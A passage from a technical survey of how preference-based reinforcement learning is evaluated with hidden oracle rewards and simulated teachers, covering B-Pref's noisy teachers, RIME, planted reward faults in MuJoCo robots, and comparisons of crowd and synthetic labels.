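The simulated teacher used this reward to give each clip a numerical rating, and the learner received at most 20 ratings. The experimenters measured *regret*, which is the oracle return of the best available policy minus that of the learned policy, so zero is ideal. Choosing clips at random left a regret of 11.8 with Swimmer and 15 with Ant. Two standard ways of choosing more informative clips did no better. The new method reduced regret to 2.4 with Swimmer and 2.2 with Ant.

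It did so by requesting only ratings that help identify the best policy. The method keeps a handful of policies that might be best, given the ratings so far. It finds the two whose difference in return is most uncertain, then requests the rating that would reduce this uncertainty the most. The other methods were meant to learn the reward everywhere, so they used many of their 20 questions on parts of the corridor that a good policy never visits. However, a Swimmer experiment took about 40 hours with this method, instead of two or three.

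The standard tasks would have given less clear results. A neural-network version of the same method learned faster than the alternatives on average across the eight standard tasks, but it did worse than choosing clips at random on HalfCheetah, even though that task was used for tuning.

The corridor has two weaknesses as a test. The first is that the learner received a lot of help with the form of the hidden reward. The reward model's inputs included which cell the robot was in and how fast it was moving in that cell, and the hidden reward is an exact weighted sum of those inputs. Some help was unavoidable, because the usual observations leave out the robot's position.

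The other weakness is that the oracle only loosely captures the goal "go there and stop", if that is the intended goal. Speed added up over time is distance, so without discounting, the return depends only on how far the robot is from the goal at the end. A robot that overshoots by five metres and gets back just in time scores as well as one that stops at the goal and stays there. Discounting lowers the score for the detour, but doesn't fully fix the problem.

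### Planting a fault in the reward

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, changed the reward differently, by adding a deliberate fault to it. The agent receives this faulty reward at every step. The oracle is the reward without the fault, which the agent never sees and the experimenters use only for scoring. They test whether the agent will keep pursuing the original task when exploiting the fault would give it more reward.

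| Robot | What triggers the false reward | Size of the false reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | The fingertip stays in one small region for 15 steps in a row | 50, once |
| Ant | Contact forces above 400 while moving forward faster than 3.5 | 10 times the contact force |
| HalfCheetah | The front tip drops below −0.23 m while running faster than 6 | 1 for each millimetre below zero |

The Ant and HalfCheetah faults imitate sensors that fail under rough treatment, and the Reacher fault works like a hidden button. The false rewards are much larger than the normal ones. A cheetah running at 6 metres per second normally earns about 6 per step, while the fault adds at least 230 per step for HalfCheetah and at least 4,000 for Ant. Reacher's default reward is never above zero, so the fault's 50 points outweigh anything the arm can earn by reaching its target.

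TD3, a standard training algorithm, learned to exploit the faults. The new method first learns a reward model from random movement, which rarely triggers a fault. Later, when a step's reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with that step and one without. It then scores both copies using its current reward model and value estimates, and discards the step if the copy trained on it scores lower. Over ten runs per task, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the oracle reward.

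However, a simpler control did equally well. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the random phase and trained an agent on its predictions, without checking any steps. This agent matched the oracle-trained agent on all three MuJoCo tasks. The random data contained hardly any false rewards, so the frozen model had already learned something close to the true reward. The MuJoCo results therefore show that the agent can ignore the planted faults, but not that the check is needed. Better evidence for the check comes from a small grid-based task, where the frozen model failed in nine of ten runs and the full method succeeded.

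In one Ant run with the frozen model, the agent exploited errors in the learned reward. Its predicted return rose far above anything the robot could achieve, while its true performance collapsed. Without the hidden oracle, an experimenter would have had only the learned reward to go by, and this would have looked like the best run.

### What is lost without an oracle

A user study in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) happens to show the difference between having an oracle and not having one. Twenty people with no prior knowledge of the tasks each taught one robot in two 30-minute sessions, comparing pairs of clips in one and rating single clips as good or bad in the other. Seven people taught HalfCheetah to run, seven taught Swimmer to swim, and six taught Hopper to do a backflip.

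The default reward could score the first two tasks. Ratings worked about as well as comparisons or better by this measure. One participant's rating-trained cheetah failed, finishing with a score below −10, while the others usually ended above 20. With these scores, the experimenters could look separately at the participants whose training had gone well.

The backflip could not be scored this way. White and colleagues made videos of the policies that the six participants had trained, published the best one from each method, and judged that the flip learned from ratings was closer to what they had in mind. This shows that untrained people can teach a backflip in half an hour. But they compared only one hand-picked video from each method, so readers can't tell whether the other five participants also succeeded. Since one in seven failed on an easy running task, it would be useful to know how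 many failed here.

The study measured effort on all three tasks. Participants gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute, and found rating less demanding. Hejna and Sadigh describe scoring clips as harder than comparing them, though two categories are presumably easier to use than a long numerical scale.

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) went further with new behaviours in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their program sorts clips into groups of similar movements, and a person compares whole groups at once.

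| Robot | New behaviour | Preferences | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Standing up | 601 | About 35 minutes |
| Walker | Doing the splits | 616 | 40 minutes |
| Hopper | Double backflip | 1,032 | 34 minutes |

The double backflip took 34 minutes and the single one just under an hour, but the numbers of preferences aren't comparable, because one judgement about two groups produces as many preferences as there are clips in the larger group. The only evidence for the three behaviours is again video, and nobody taught the same behaviours by ordinary comparisons to see whether that would have taken longer.

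Kompatscher and colleagues had to return to tasks with a known reward to test their claim that group comparisons work better. They simulated teachers on six of these tasks, including the default goals of Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, and their interactive method scored 69% higher on average than ordinary comparisons. Two details weaken this result. First, the simulated teacher chose which groups to compare by looking at their true average returns, so the oracle influenced the questions as well as the answers. The experimenters argue that a person browsing the clips can also see which are good, but a person wouldn't see it so exactly. Second, the interactive method collected more preferences, 690 against 400. When both methods had the same number, the interactive one still scored higher, but the difference was no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.078$).

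So the new behaviours show the range of the method, but the statistics come only from the default tasks. An oracle reward for the splits would have let the experimenters demonstrate a new behaviour and collect statistics on it. It would need little more than the angle between the thighs and the height and tilt of the torso, all of which the simulator records.

### When the oracle and the viewer disagree

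An oracle may reward the wrong thing. Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, trained Hopper and Walker on forward speed alone, and the robots bounced and scooted along the ground. They hopped and ran upright only after the experimenters added a second reward, which favours postures that are unstable but still controllable. If the intended goal is hopping, an oracle that measures only speed will give scooting a good score.

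An oracle can also penalise the right behaviour, most easily when parts of the default task remain after the goal has changed. The 2017 penalty for leaving the permitted range of postures makes sense for running, but keeping it while teaching backflips would penalise every correct flip, because a flip has to pass through the forbidden angles.

One remedy is to use two kinds of score. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) did this in *ROOT*, which presents a system where language models write reward functions from a task description such as "Run forward as fast as possible." ROOT trains a robot on each candidate reward, has a video-reading AI model describe what the robot did, and uses that account to improve the next candidate. They compared ROOT with five other systems (Eureka, Text2Reward, Language2Reward, CARD and LAPP). They computed one score from the simulator's records and got the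 other from a video model, which rated how well the behaviour matched the task description on a scale up to 5. For HalfCheetah, the simulator score was average speed multiplied by average survival. For an Ant told to crawl sideways like a crab, it was the accuracy of the leg contacts while the robot was moving.

| System | HalfCheetah, simulator | HalfCheetah, video | Ant crab-crawl, simulator | Ant crab-crawl, video |
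|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward | 7.08 | 4.11 | 65.2% | 2.72 |
| ROOT | 6.99 | 4.33 | 47.7% | 4.44 |
| CARD | 6.75 | 4.33 | 1.4% | 2.56 |
| Language2Reward | 6.50 | 4.33 | 32.3% | 3.67 |
| LAPP | 3.42 | 4.33 | 31.2% | 3.39 |
| Eureka | 1.79 | 4.11 | 1.8% | 2.56 |

On HalfCheetah, the video model gave the same rating to robots with simulator scores of 3.42 and 6.99. The instruction was to run as fast as possible, so the simulator score is the better measure. Like a person, a video model can recognize that a robot is running but is bad at judging its speed.

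On the crab-crawl, five of the six systems rank in nearly the same order on both scores. Text2Reward is the exception, with the best leg contacts and one of the worst video ratings. Perhaps its ant moved its legs in the right pattern but didn't look like a crab, or perhaps the video model was wrong. The experimenter can't determine which from the two scores alone, but can use the disagreement to choose which video to watch.

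The video ratings also favour ROOT because it uses a video model's comments throughout its search and to choose its final policy, which is close to optimising for a high rating from a video model. Across all seven tasks, ROOT's average rating was 4.14, against 3.56 for the best alternative. People comparing pairs of videos showed a more modest preference for ROOT's behaviour, choosing it between 51% and 63% of the time.

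### How to write an oracle for a new goal

The backflip is a good example to work through, because its formula is public and its faults are easy to find.

The experimenter first describes the goal in plain words, including what would not count. A description of the backflip might be "Jump, turn backwards through a full circle in the air, land on the foot, and repeat. Rolling on the floor doesn't count." The experimenter then finds simulator quantities that match each part and checks that the reward network's inputs contain them. Hopper's observations include the torso's height, angle and rotation speed, which cover most of this description. The experimenter must also remove any default bonuses, penalties and episode-ending conditions that conflict with the new goal.

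Next, the experimenter trains several agents directly on the oracle. If they don't learn the behaviour, a low score for a learned reward doesn't show that the reward is bad, because even a perfect one would have failed. If they do learn it, their scores can be compared with those of agents trained on the learned reward. As with the 2 m/s goal, an agent trained for as long on the default reward should score badly on the oracle.

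Then somebody has to watch the trained agents. OpenAI's formula passes the previous check, since agents trained on it do flip. The team could tell that the flips were inelegant only by watching them, and the formula has no term for elegance or for landing upright.

Finally, the experimenter should try to earn a high return in ways that a person would reject. This often takes only a few lines of arithmetic and no training. The following estimates apply the published formula to eight seconds of behaviour and assume the motors are idle except when the robot is rocking.

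| Behaviour | Real backflips | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 |
| Does two backflips at standing height | 2 | 2,200 |
| Rocks back and forth four times per second | 0 | 3,200 |
| Rolls backwards along the floor four times | 0 | 3,400 |

The rocking hopper swings half a radian each way, with an average multiplier of 3 on the backward swing and 1.4 on the forward one. The rolling hopper keeps its torso at about 0.3 metres, where the multiplier is still 1.09. Real flips need the motors, so they would earn more than the table shows. A real hopper might not manage to rock or roll like this, but the formula doesn't rule out either trick. A simulated teacher that used the formula would prefer clips of rolling to clips of slower, correct flips.

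Removing the multiplier would fix the rocking, because forward swings would then cancel out backward ones. The oracle could exclude rolling by rewarding only completed flips, giving one point whenever the torso has turned through a full circle and the robot is standing on its foot again. This matches the description much better but is hard to learn from. An untrained hopper never completes a flip, so an agent trained on the count would get no guidance, and a simulated teacher would label nearly every early pair a tie. Christiano and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in Atari games, where two clips often both scored zero. They found that ties still help the reward network, as long as they aren't too common.

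The practical solution is to write both the smooth formula and a count of completed flips. The formula generates the labels and trains the comparison agent, and the count scores the results. Gandhi and colleagues counted flips by hand, but a script can do this because the simulator's torso angle keeps increasing past a full turn. The count plays no part in the labels, so it can be used to detect a robot that has learned to satisfy the formula without doing a backflip.

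## Simulated teachers that make mistakes: the B-Pref benchmark

Even with a well-written oracle, a simulated teacher is unrealistically reliable. A person who compares 700 pairs of clips will sometimes click the wrong button, forget how a clip began, or have no preference between the two. The *B-Pref* benchmark (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses simulated teachers that make mistakes in controlled ways. Experimenters still score the result with the oracle reward, so they can measure how much each kind of mistake lowers the score.

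### How the teacher chooses an answer

The teacher receives two clips of $H$ steps each and goes through four steps in order:

1. If both clips have a total oracle reward below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it discards the pair.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it calls the pair a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random, using the formula below.
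4. With probability $\epsilon$, it reports the opposite of that preference.

The formula for the third step is the Bradley-Terry model with two extra settings, $\beta$ and $\gamma$:

$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta D}},\qquad D=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,(r^1_t-r^2_t)$$

$D$ is clip 1's lead over clip 2. The rationality constant $\beta$ controls how reliably the teacher picks the leading clip. At $\beta=0$ the teacher picks either clip with equal probability, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity the probability that it picks the leading clip approaches 1.

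The discount $\gamma$ makes the teacher short-sighted by giving early steps less weight. With $\gamma=0.9$ and clips of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. Such a teacher prefers a clip in which the cheetah starts too fast and settles at 2 metres per second to one with the same errors in reverse order, although the oracle scores the two equally. The skip and tie checks sum the rewards without discounting.

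Lee and colleagues test six teachers. One, called Oracle, makes no mistakes. Each of the other five differs from Oracle in a single setting, which isolates the effect of each kind of error.

| Teacher | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\epsilon$ | $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ | $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistake | ∞ | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
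| Skip | ∞ | 1 | 0 | Adaptive | 0 |
| Equal | ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 | Adaptive |
| Myopic | ∞ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adaptive thresholds follow the agent's progress:

$$\delta = 0.1\times\frac{H}{T}\times R_{\text{avg}}$$

Here $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the agent's current average oracle return. The threshold is a tenth of an average clip's return. If a walker averages 800 points over 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip averages 40 points and the threshold is 4. The Equal teacher calls a tie when two clips are less than 4 points apart, and the Skip teacher discards a pair when neither clip scores at least 4. Both teachers become stricter as the agent improves. A person's standards might rise similarly, but a person wouldn't know the agent's exact average.

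Stoc and Mistake teachers both give wrong labels, but *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that a Stoc teacher errs mainly on close comparisons, whereas a Mistake teacher mislabels easy and hard ones alike. For example, a Mistake teacher prefers a fallen walker to a walking one 10% of the time, which a Stoc teacher almost never does.

### Four tasks and two methods

Two of the four tasks involve locomotion and come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of MuJoCo environments separate from Gymnasium's. In Walker-walk, a two-dimensional robot has to walk on two legs, and in Quadruped-walk, a robot has to walk on four. Each step in the suite earns a reward between 0 and 1, so an episode of 1,000 steps earns at most 1,000 points.

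The other two are manipulation tasks from Meta-world, which also runs on MuJoCo. In Button Press, a robot arm presses a button, and in Sweep Into, it sweeps a ball into a hole. The simulated teacher uses a detailed reward to label clips of the arm, but the experimenters score the arm by how often it completes the task. An arm that learned to collect this reward without completing the task would score badly.

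For locomotion, the score is the normalised return. Lee and colleagues ran each condition ten times and reported the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

B-Pref compares two methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is the 2017 method with a newer training algorithm, PPO, which discards old experience. PEBBLE, from earlier work by Lee, Smith and Abbeel, first lets the robot explore without any labels, rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states. It then keeps all the robot's experience and recalculates the stored rewards whenever the reward network changes.

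PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most of the tasks, with a large lead on the manipulation tasks. Lee and colleagues gave PrefPPO and the comparison agents the same exploration phase, so PEBBLE's advantage probably comes from reusing old experience.

### The cost of wrong labels

Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, and often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues show these results as graphs. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives numbers from later runs of PEBBLE with most of the same teachers. The table shows returns for the two locomotion tasks and success rates for Button Press and Hammer, a Meta-world task in which the arm hammers a screw into a wall. Each number is the average of five runs. The label counts are for the 10% to 30% rows, and the other rows appear to use the same counts.

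| Teacher | Walker (500 labels) | Quadruped (2,000) | Button Press (10,000) | Hammer (20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 100% | 48% |
| Mistake, 10% wrong | 749 | 292 | 93% | 37% |
| Mistake, 20% wrong | 490 | 171 | 22% | 20% |
| Mistake, 30% wrong | 230 | 125 | 18% | 16% |

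Cheng and colleagues write that a 10% error rate can degrade performance dramatically. In these results, that happened only on Quadruped, where the return fell by more than half. Walker fell by about 15% and Button Press by 7 percentage points, but at a 20% error rate the method almost stopped working on Button Press. A method can seem robust at one error rate and fail at the next, so we learn little about its robustness from a single setting of $\epsilon$.

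The 2017 method assumes that 10% of answers are random, which makes only 5% of labels wrong, because half of the random answers are right by chance. The Mistake teacher gets 10% of labels wrong. Lee and colleagues tried a similar correction on Walker with 500 labels, replacing each label of 1 with 0.95, but it hardly helped.

More surprisingly, PEBBLE did better with the Equal and Skip teachers than with the perfect one. Lee and colleagues found this on Quadruped, and the same holds for Walker and Hammer in Cheng and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that a perfect teacher gives the same label whether one clip beats the other by 0.01 or by 40, so the reward network is trained to separate two almost identical clips as firmly as a good one and a bad one. A tie label adds the information that the two clips' oracle rewards are about equal.

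This benefit may be specific to PEBBLE. MRN, another method that Cheng and colleagues tested, did best on Quadruped with the perfect teacher, scoring 683 against 667 with Equal and 653 with Skip. The standard deviation across PEBBLE's five Quadruped runs with the perfect teacher was also large, at 194, which is more than its gain from either Equal or Skip. The result from Lee and colleagues is better evidence because it comes from ten runs.

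Lee and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare ways of choosing which pairs to ask about. On Quadruped, asking about the pairs whose outcomes were hardest for the reward networks to predict worked best, even though the Equal teacher labeled more of these pairs as ties. In the 2017 experiments, choosing pairs by disagreement lowered scores on some tasks.

### Why a new goal needs new settings

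B-Pref's settings suit rewards that are mostly positive and have a familiar scale. The oracle reward for the 2 m/s goal is $-|v-2|$, which is never positive and has an unfamiliar scale. The three-step segments A and B from the earlier example score −1.0 and −3.0 under this reward.

The Stoc teacher prefers A with probability 0.88. But this number depends on how the experimenter happened to write the oracle:

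| Oracle reward | Lead of A over B | Chance that Stoc picks A |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| As written, in metres per second | 2 | 0.88 |
| In kilometres per hour | 7.2 | 0.9993 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 20 | 0.999999998 |

All four versions describe the same goal and rank every pair of clips the same way, but the teacher is barely better than chance with the first and errs about twice in a billion answers with the last. An experimenter who used the last version could report that a method is robust to a Stoc teacher when the teacher had made no mistakes. Longer clips also make the teacher err less often. Lee and colleagues made the Skip and Equal thresholds adaptive because reward scales differ between tasks, but they kept $\beta$ at 1 for all four tasks.

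The Skip rule fails in a different way. With a threshold of 0, step 1 discards any pair in which both totals are negative. Under the 2 m/s oracle, it discards every pair unless one clip holds exactly 2 metres per second throughout. Even the Oracle teacher has $\delta_{\text{skip}}=0$, so an experimenter who followed the published pseudocode literally would get no labels from that teacher. Code that treats 0 as "never skip" avoids this. The default Reacher task has the same problem, because its rewards are never positive either.

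Adaptive thresholds don't help. Suppose the cheetah is off by 1 metre per second on average, so its average return is −1,000. For a three-step clip, the threshold is $0.1\times\frac{3}{1000}\times(-1000)=-0.3$. The Skip teacher discards A and B because the better of them scores only −1.0. It keeps a pair only if at least one clip's error is at most a tenth of the average. The Equal teacher never declares a tie, because the gap between two totals can't fall below a negative threshold. It therefore behaves like the Oracle teacher, and an experimenter would find that ties make no difference.

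One possible fix is to add a constant to the oracle at each step. This leaves the ranking of clips unchanged, but the size of the constant determines which pairs count as equal. With 2 added, the average return becomes 1,000, the threshold is 0.3 and the Equal teacher prefers A. With 10 added, the threshold is 2.7 and the same teacher labels A and B a tie.

Adding a constant to the reward also changes the normalised return, which ranks agents backwards when returns are negative. A large constant makes the returns positive but shrinks the differences between agents' normalised returns. If the experimenter adds 10 per step, a cheetah that stands still for 1,000 steps scores 8,000 and a perfect one scores 10,000, so an agent that has learned nothing has a normalised return of 0.8. Subtracting a motionless robot's return from both returns, as before, removes the effect of the constant.

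An experimenter with a new goal can instead set the teachers' parameters from data, for example by training once with the Oracle teacher and saving the pairs it compared. For each pair, the Stoc teacher's chance of error is $1/(1+e^{\beta|D|})$. Choosing the $\beta$ that makes these chances average 10% means that Stoc and Mistake give equally many wrong labels and differ only in which pairs they get wrong. The experimenter can also use these pairs to set the thresholds, for example by treating the closest tenth as ties. Rescaling the oracle or adding a constant to it may change the $\beta$ and thresholds this procedure gives, but the teachers will behave the same way as long as all clips have the same length.

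*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref's errors to users who label one clip at a time, which requires choosing new settings. Its version of skipping removes clips at random, so it no longer represents a person who passes over poor clips.

### Six kinds of feedback from one oracle

People can give feedback other than comparisons between clips, and an oracle reward can simulate it. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) generated six kinds of feedback from the same oracle. For each task, they trained five expert agents on the oracle reward and kept the best four. They then recorded 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps from different stages of the experts' training and produced the feedback automatically. The last column applies each kind to the 2 m/s goal.

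| Feedback | How the program produces it | With the 2 m/s oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Divides the range of clip returns into ten equal bands, numbered 1 to 10 | If the worst clip scores −7, A gets 9 and B gets 6 |
| Comparison | Reports which return is larger, leaving out near-ties | A is better than B |
| Correction | Restarts an expert from the beginning of a clip and keeps the result if it is better | An expert's clip is better than B |
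| Demonstration | Pairs an expert's clip with random movement | An expert's clip is better than barely moving |
| Description | Groups similar states and actions and gives each group's average reward | Running at about 3 m/s is worth −1 |
| Descriptive preference | Compares the average rewards of two groups | About 2 m/s is better than about 3 m/s |

Ratings have a scale problem like the Stoc teacher's. Adding to the data one clip of a cheetah running at 10 metres per second, which scores −24, widens the bands and changes the ratings for A and B to 10 and 9.

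For each kind of feedback, Metz and colleagues trained a reward network, froze it and trained new agents on it in ten environments, six of them with MuJoCo robots. With error-free feedback, some kinds produced agents as good as the experts in three environments, but results on Ant and Swimmer were clearly worse than with the oracle reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, although demonstrations worked best on Swimmer, and comparisons had no general advantage.

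This isn't a fair test because some kinds of feedback give much more information than others. A comparison gives one bit, while a description gives the oracle's average value in one small region, and the learner receives 10,000 descriptions. For the 2 m/s goal, descriptions of running at 1, 2 and 3 m/s would give −1, 0 and −1, which is enough to show where the peak is. The success of descriptions mostly shows that a network can learn a function from its values. A person who could supply 10,000 such values could practically write the oracle. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice.

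Demonstrations give the least information about this goal. The expert runs at 2 metres per second and the random cheetah barely moves, so "faster is better" is consistent with every pair. Demonstrations and corrections also depend on experts trained on the hidden reward, and no such experts exist for a goal nobody has written down.

Agents trained on Humanoid, a simulated human body, came close to the experts in normalised return even when the learned reward correlated poorly with the oracle. This result needs care because Gymnasium's default Humanoid gives 5 points for every step on which the robot stays up. Standing still for 1,000 steps therefore scores about 5,000 points, or 86% of the experts' average of 5,818. Episodes also end when the robot falls, which can itself teach it to stay up. Training a control agent with a constant reward would show how much of the score required a learned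 reward.

On Walker2D, the normalised return depends on which expert run is used for comparison. The five expert runs scored between 3,098 and 5,860, so an agent with a return of 4,000 has a normalised return of 1.29 against the worst expert and 0.68 against the best. Normalised returns should therefore be based on several comparison runs and reported with the variation between them.

Metz and colleagues introduced errors by adding noise to the oracle rewards and regenerating the feedback. This mostly flips comparisons between similar clips, as a Stoc teacher does. Descriptions were most robust on HalfCheetah, and moderate noise sometimes even improved the agents, especially with corrections. They warn that this method may underestimate human error, because people also misclick on easy pairs.

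### Teachers that explain their choices

A simulated teacher can also give a reason for its preference. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets people add a written explanation to each comparison. A language model turns the text into a feature, such as speed, and records whether the person liked it and whether it was high or low. The program then finds the moments in the preferred clip where that feature was highest or lowest, and raises or lowers the learned reward there.

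For the MuJoCo tests, the oracle produced the explanations directly in this coded form. It had a 10% error rate when comparing clips, and cited a feature whenever its value crossed a set threshold. With 200 queries, the method learned faster on HalfCheetah and Reacher than ordinary comparisons did with 400. On HalfCheetah it reached a return of 2,378. With explanations alone, the return was only 635 with 200 queries and 968 with 400, so the method needed the preference labels as well as the explanations.

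However, the oracle's explanations cited forward speed for HalfCheetah and the fingertip's distance from the target for Reacher, which make up almost the entire default reward in each task. The explanations therefore gave the learner most of what it had to find out, namely which of its inputs mattered.

The 2 m/s goal would be a harder test because explanations are limited to whether speed was high or low, and the right speed is neither. The experimenter could add "distance from 2 metres per second" to the list of features, but that would give the learner the oracle reward.

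In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) has the teacher mark the moments that mattered in each clip. To simulate these marks, Karalus applies integrated gradients, a standard technique for explaining neural networks, to a policy that has already learned the task. The technique estimates which steps influenced that policy most. Karalus trained Walker, HalfCheetah and Hopper agents with 700 comparisons, ten times per condition, and used PEBBLE without the marks as the baseline.

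With a perfect teacher, the marks clearly sped up learning only on Hopper. On the other two robots, the average was higher with the marks, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Both methods eventually reached the same return. Karalus then repeated the test with B-Pref's imperfect teachers and found clear gains in several cases and no losses. The marks still came from a policy that had mastered the task, and a person might well mark other moments. Karalus calls the simulated oracle a weakness of the evaluation, but chose it because a small study with people could not have supported statistical conclusions.

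### Building a method to withstand the teachers

Once a benchmark defines the errors, researchers can design methods to remove them. Cheng and colleagues did this for the Mistake teacher. Their method, RIME, checks how surprising each label is to the current reward network. If the network gave the teacher's answer a probability of $p$, the surprise is $-\ln p$. RIME handles a label in one of three ways:

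- It trains on labels with low surprise. On Walker the cut-off settled at 0.97, which corresponds to $p=0.38$.
- It ignores labels with more surprise than that.
- It reverses labels with a surprise above 6.9, to which the network gave less than one chance in a thousand.

The cut-off is looser early in training, when the network has learned little. RIME also trains the reward network during the exploration phase, so that it doesn't start with random predictions.

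With 30% wrong labels, RIME scored 741 on Walker, compared with PEBBLE's 431. It pressed the button in 80% of attempts, compared with 22% for PEBBLE, and succeeded at Hammer in 58%, compared with 9%. These tests used more labels than those in the table above. Hammer used 80,000, which would take a person 67 hours at three seconds per label. RIME had no advantage on Cheetah-run, where it scored 602 and PEBBLE scored 605, averaged over five error rates.

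RIME assumes that a very surprising label is probably wrong, which is true of the Mistake teacher. With a new goal, however, such a label may be the most important one so far. Suppose the learner has been trained only on slow clips of the 2 m/s cheetah and has learned to reward speed, at a quarter of a point per metre per second. The cheetah speeds up, and the teacher compares 30-step versions of A and B. The teacher correctly prefers A, but the learned reward puts B ahead by 7.5 points. The surprise is 7.5, so RIME reverses the correct label and trains the network to score B, where the cheetah runs too fast, above A. The default walking and running tasks are unlikely to expose this problem, because labels from early and late in training mostly agree.

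Cheng and colleagues also studied RIME's settings on Walker with 30% wrong labels, a condition in their main results. Success there could partly reflect tuning to a known kind of error. Their tests with B-Pref's other teachers are more convincing. With the Myopic teacher, for example, RIME scored 952 on Walker and PEBBLE 763, although RIME was not designed for short-sighted labels. Stronger evidence would come from choosing all the settings on some error models and testing them unchanged on others that the designers had not seen.

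Later work has mostly tested higher error rates. *TREND* (2025) trains three reward networks that select reliable labels for each other. When 40% of the labels on the Hammer task were wrong, about 80% of the labels TREND kept were correct. Labels from a vision-language model were harder to use than the Hammer result suggests, and an existing method that relied on them succeeded only about 20% of the time on a drawer-opening task.

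*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the chance of a wrong label depend on what the clips contain. For instance, a teacher might judge slow cheetahs correctly but usually prefer the faster of two fast ones. These errors form a consistent pattern that a reward network can learn. Once it does, its predictions match the wrong labels and conflict with the correct ones, so a filter like RIME's would remove the wrong ones only by chance.

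A small test with people suggests that their errors are not random. Cheng and colleagues asked five students without robotics training to teach Hopper a backflip with 100 labels each. Nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted the 2017 backflip formula, yet Hopper still learned to do consecutive flips with RIME. On Cheetah-run with 40% random errors, RIME had failed even with 10,000 labels. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but many of the students' "errors" may have been close calls, or cases where they judged the flip better than the formula did. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports even more disagreement, with 55% and 60% of human labels contradicting the oracle in two robot-hand datasets.

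Lee and colleagues caution that each of their teachers may not exactly model human behaviour, and suggest combining several kinds of error in one teacher. Cheng and colleagues also call for error models closer to real human labels. A combined teacher would be more demanding, but its errors would still be deviations from the oracle, so it couldn't represent a person who answers carefully and consistently but wants something the oracle leaves out.

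## Simulated teachers and people compared on the same tasks

Researchers can find out directly what a simulated teacher misses by giving the same task to it and to people. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, with one human run per task. Later studies used more people or more runs, and some tested several methods with both kinds of teacher.

### Fifty votes on every pair

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) used a version of PEBBLE to train the DeepMind Control Suite's two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. Some agents learned from an error-free simulated teacher and others from a crowd of people. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps and received 1,000 labels in ten rounds, the last at step 190,000. For the crowd labels, fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became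 the label. In all, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 judgements.

The table shows normalised returns, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | People, up to the last round | Program, up to the last round | People, afterwards | Program, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

While new labels kept coming, agents performed almost the same whether the labels came from people or the simulated teacher. Once the labels stopped and the agents had to rely on a finished reward function, those trained on the simulated teacher's labels performed better, especially at standing.

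Metcalf and colleagues think that people can no longer guide the robot well once its behaviour resembles the target. If people couldn't tell the clips apart, their votes should have scattered, but they agreed with each other more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, rose from about 0.1 to 0.45. The crowd may have agreed on something that the oracle doesn't reward. On the walking task, its labels matched the oracle less often in the last two rounds, and one robot that it had taught to walk was running, with both feet off the ground. The walking instructions, taken from the 2017 study, were to prefer the walker that moved further, so a run was a reasonable result. Asking a second group of people to compare the finished robots would have helped decide between these explanations.

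The labels can be compared more cleanly in the first round, because the crowd and the program judged the same clips for all three tasks. Their labels matched on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. Despite the mismatches, agents trained on the crowd's labels did better at first than those trained on the program's, with a normalised return of 0.87 against 0.69 for walking and 0.66 against 0.54 for standing. For running, both returns were close to 1, probably because an agent trained on the oracle can hardly run that early either.

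Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's advantage to its ties, since the program never called a pair equal. B-Pref's Equal teacher, which also declares ties, had a similar advantage over the error-free teacher. The pairs that divided the crowd were useful too. When the experimenters trained only on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the return for walking fell from 0.87 to 0.56.

### When the teacher changes which method wins

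Researchers mostly use simulated teachers to compare methods. A gap in scores between simulated and human teachers matters little for this purpose as long as the same method scores best with both.

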